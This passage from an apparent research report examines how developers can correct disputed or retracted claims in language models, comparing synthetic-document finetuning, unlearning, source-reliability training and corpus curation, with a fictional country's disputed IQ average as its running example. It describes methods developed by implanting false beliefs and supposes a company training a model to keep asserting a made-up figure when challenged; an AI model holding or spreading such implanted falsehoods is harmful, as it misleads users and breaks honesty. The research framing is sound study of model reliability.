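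A developer could use the same method to correct a figure. Documents that repeat 84 and label it false would probably still teach the model 84, as *Negation Neglect* and the failed warnings in Slocum and colleagues' study suggest. It would make more sense to write varied documents that take the dispute for granted, such as a textbook chapter on how the compilers chose their samples, or a forecast that uses a range because no reliable average exists. Nobody has tested whether a model can learn "experts disagree about this number" as deeply as it learns a number.

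As a side effect, the model may raise the subject unprompted. A model trained on false trial results for the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and putting a tag at the start of each synthetic document reduced this but didn't eliminate it. Similarly, a model corrected about Veltria's IQ might mention it to someone planning a holiday there.

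Other evidence suggests that such training doesn't always carry over to practical tasks. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on closely related questions but not its behaviour on practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed political views did influence a later task. The two studies' results may differ because a model can work out the physical consequences of an oven's temperature, while facts about farming change behaviour only when combined with a value judgement. Using a national average in a forecast seems closer to the oven example, because it doesn't require a value judgement.

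### Unlearning a claim

Unlearning is meant to remove a claim from a model without replacing it. Paul and colleagues tested it on 438 claims from papers in Dolma, of which 141 came from the 91 retracted papers and the rest from papers in computer science and medicine. To show why unlearning might be useful, they give an example in which OLMo 3 7B confidently repeated an invalidated finding without properly accounting for its later correction or retraction.

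For each claim, GPT-5 wrote up to eight questions, including multiple-choice and true-or-false ones. The researchers split the questions into two sets, trained the model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both. If the training had removed the claim, the model should have failed both sets. They also tested it on material it was supposed to keep, such as claims from papers that the original paper cited.

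The simplest method, gradient difference, changes the weights $\theta$ in small steps:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, w_r \nabla L_{\text{retain}} + \eta\, w_f \nabla L_{\text{forget}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $w_r$ and $w_f$ set the balance between keeping and forgetting. The first change makes the answers worth keeping more probable, and the second makes the unwanted ones less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes unwanted answers less probable, but its effect weakens once they are much less probable than in the original model. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers after training on the first set, where NPO also trained on material to keep.

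| Model and method | Trained questions | Other questions, same claims | MMLU, a general exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, original | 87.9 | 84.6 | 58.8 |
| Gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| NPO | 62.8 | 75.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 84.6 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| Gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| NPO | 33.1 | 12.8 | 51.1 |

In most cases, the model forgot much more on the questions it trained on than on the others. Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings without removing the underlying claim. In one exception, OLMo trained on the second set instead, and gradient difference lowered its score on the first from 87.9% to 54.9%, although a more lenient measure, which credits similar wording, fell by only 12 points.

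Llama with NPO did fail both sets, but it also became much less accurate on other questions. Its MMLU score fell from 64.8% to 51.1%. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Its score on claims from the cited papers fell from 83.7% to 66.2%.

Even this result may not show forgetting. Most of the questions list the possible answers, so guessing would probably score higher than 12.8%. Garbled replies could explain the low score, but the model could also have learned to avoid the right answer, which would require it to still identify that answer. In several examples from the computer science papers, all five methods that the team tried produced the opposite of the claim, such as "near-zero" for "substantial". Paul and colleagues count these as successes. For a retracted paper they would be new errors, because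 a retraction withdraws the evidence for a claim without showing that the opposite is true.

Other experiments find that the knowledge often survives unlearning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, had models unlearn invented facts in one language, then questioned them in others. The unlearning acted mostly in the later layers, which turn internal activity into words. Pushing that activity in a single direction recovered 50% of the lost knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that later finetuning on loosely related text can bring back unlearned material. It recommends paraphrasing the unwanted text in many ways before unlearning it, which fits Slocum and colleagues' finding about varied documents.

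A model can also work out an unlearned fact from related ones. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) finds that this is often possible, and proposes removing enough of the supporting facts to block every such inference. For Veltria, those would include its neighbours' scores and the lengths of its borders, from which anyone can recalculate the 84. But border lengths are true and useful, and deleting them to hide a disputed average would do more harm than good.

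The results of unlearning may also depend on a model's training history. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports an experiment that trained a model on the same material in six different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure each time. In four cases the procedure suppressed only the targeted wording, and in the other two it also suppressed a paraphrase. A developer who tests a method on one model therefore can't assume it will work on another.

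Unlearning also requires deciding which text the model should forget. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (*What to Forget in Unlearning?*, 2026) point out that people who ask for a song's removal rarely know which documents in the corpus contain it. When the team chose the documents by searching for relevant text, unlearning did not selectively remove the songs and books. A disputed table with thousands of partial copies would pose the same problem.

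### Teaching a model to judge what it retrieves

Correcting a model's weights doesn't help much if a search returns the old figure. The model then has to judge the sources in its prompt. *The SMeL Test*, from August 2025, tested models with documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the styles of sources ranging from *Encyclopædia Britannica* to fan fiction. Each document had a web address, and the prompt included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

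In one task, the only relevant document was a 4chan post, a piece of fan fiction or an anonymous rant, so the model should have declined to answer. OpenAI's o3 answered anyway at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, did so in 37% of cases with 4chan and 71% with fan fiction. The scoring is harsh, because an answer that gave the number and named the fan-fiction site as its source would apparently also count as a failure, though such an answer could be the most useful reply when a statistic is disputed.

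Models did far better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. o3 missed the reliable number in at most 8% of cases for 11 of the 12 pairs of sources, and GPT-4o missed it in 10% to 34%. Summaries were harder. When the models summarised a topic from one reliable document and one piece of fan fiction, material from the story appeared in 7% to 25% of Gemini's summaries and about half of o3's. In one case, Gemini's reasoning stated that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme that existed only in the story. All the models could identify the better source when asked directly, but they often didn't apply that judgment when writing.

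*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models up to GPT-5 on questions with numerical answers, including World Bank statistics such as Angola's ratio of pupils to teachers. After each answer, the researchers told the model that a particular news outlet gave another figure and asked again. A model that ignored reliability would change its answer more for the more reliable outlet in 50% of matched pairs. The 13 models did so in 51% or 52%. They responded slightly more to an outlet's popularity than to its reliability, though only weakly to either. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on the leading models of late 2026.

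Newer models were better at judging the numbers. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when an outlet contradicted it, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer models were no better at judging the outlets, which may be partly reasonable, since even a good newspaper has no special authority on Angolan schools. The models were also much less accurate about countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and they used outside evidence best on question sets where they already did well. Retrieval may therefore help least with the countries whose IQ figures are most in doubt.

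Asking a model to rate an outlet and then answer again raised the correlation between the outlet's reliability and its influence from about 0.03 to 0.09. Influence correlated more strongly with the model's own ratings, at 0.46. The weak correlation with reliability therefore comes partly from poor ratings and partly from answers that don't reflect those ratings.

Statistics that look rigorous can also mislead a model. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models on a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes backed its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error more than 50 times too small for its sample. Claude Opus 4.5 spotted that flaw every time when it reviewed the claim alone. In the chat, however, it gave the source almost the same weight with impossible statistics as with valid ones (0.67 and 0.68,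 where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following this one). A model might likewise give too much weight to a figure such as 45.07 for Sierra Leone because of its false precision.

When given a checklist of the exact flaws to look for, the two strongest models Pradhan and Goley tested reduced the weight they gave a source more if its statistics were impossible than if they were valid. GPT-5.4's weight fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Opus 4.5's weight also fell more for the impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley still conclude that instructions to check the statistics produce only blanket scepticism, and they stress that the checklist is unrealistic because its writer has to know the flaw in advance. However, a developer does know the main objections to the national IQ tables and could list them.

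Finetuning can correct some habits more permanently. Schuster and colleagues developed a method that reduced the effect of repeated claims by up to 79.2%, while the models kept at least 72.5% of their original preference for better sources. This would help keep models from giving a table extra weight because many websites have copied it. Models may also be able to learn from a source's record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models adjusted their trust in a peer based on its past accuracy, but warns that a single rating per source is too crude because credibility depends on the claim.

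### Curation or post-training

The best argument for curation is that a model can't output information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning the missing biology, whereas Xiang and colleagues recovered up to 90% of unlearned facts with one adjustment. Filtering also didn't harm performance on unrelated subjects, unlike the one unlearning run in the table that affected both sets of questions. And it doesn't require anyone to notice a problem in the finished model, which Alber and colleagues found standard tests can miss.

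A developer who filters out a page by mistake has to train the model again to include it. With post-training, a developer can respond to a new retraction within days, and can go back to the earlier weights if the correction turns out to be wrong. Slocum and colleagues' results are the best evidence that post-training can change more than the wording of a model's answers.

The price is low only for a short list of corrections. Gracia estimates that the scientific part of Dolma contains about 12,200 retracted papers. At Paul and colleagues' average of about 1.5 claims per paper, writing 40,000 documents to correct each claim would cost between $300,000 and $1.5 million and add about 380 billion tokens of training text, more than twice the size of C4. Many claims would need fewer documents, but at this scale filtering looks cheaper for papers that journals retracted before training began.

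A more serious objection is that post-training replaces the record with the developer's judgement. Slocum and colleagues developed their method by implanting falsehoods, and it does not require the implanted claim to be true. A company could write 40,000 documents in which Veltria averages 97 and train a model to keep giving that figure when challenged, although no researcher ever measured it. Curation depends on judgement too, but the pages that remain have real authors, whom readers can look up and criticise. Developers could answer part of this objection by publishing the synthetic documents. They could also limit the documents to describing the dispute without settling it.

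More post-training isn't always better. Pradhan and Goley found that the post-training they examined strengthened the models' tendency to rely on text that sounds methodical, but didn't teach them to check the numbers.

The two approaches can be combined, and Li and colleagues showed in an experiment with 4chan posts that choices about the corpus can affect how well later corrections work. *The SMeL Test* suggests labelling documents by source during pretraining, so that post-training can build on those labels to teach a model to prefer better sources. So far, researchers have tried such labels only in small models without modern post-training.

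Developers can use the same curated records, such as a list of retractions, to filter the corpus, label pages as a system retrieves them, and check answers before the user sees them. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues built an answer check from a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful responses, though nearly a fifth of its warnings were false alarms. A similar database could record that Veltria's average IQ is disputed, though it could not establish the correct figure.

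For a contested figure, the most defensible approach is probably to keep pages from both sides in the training data, train the model to describe the dispute, and then test it on questions that never mention IQ. A developer who tested the model only by asking for the average IQ would approve one that declines to give it but still forecasts that 14% of Veltrian teenagers will reach the British average.
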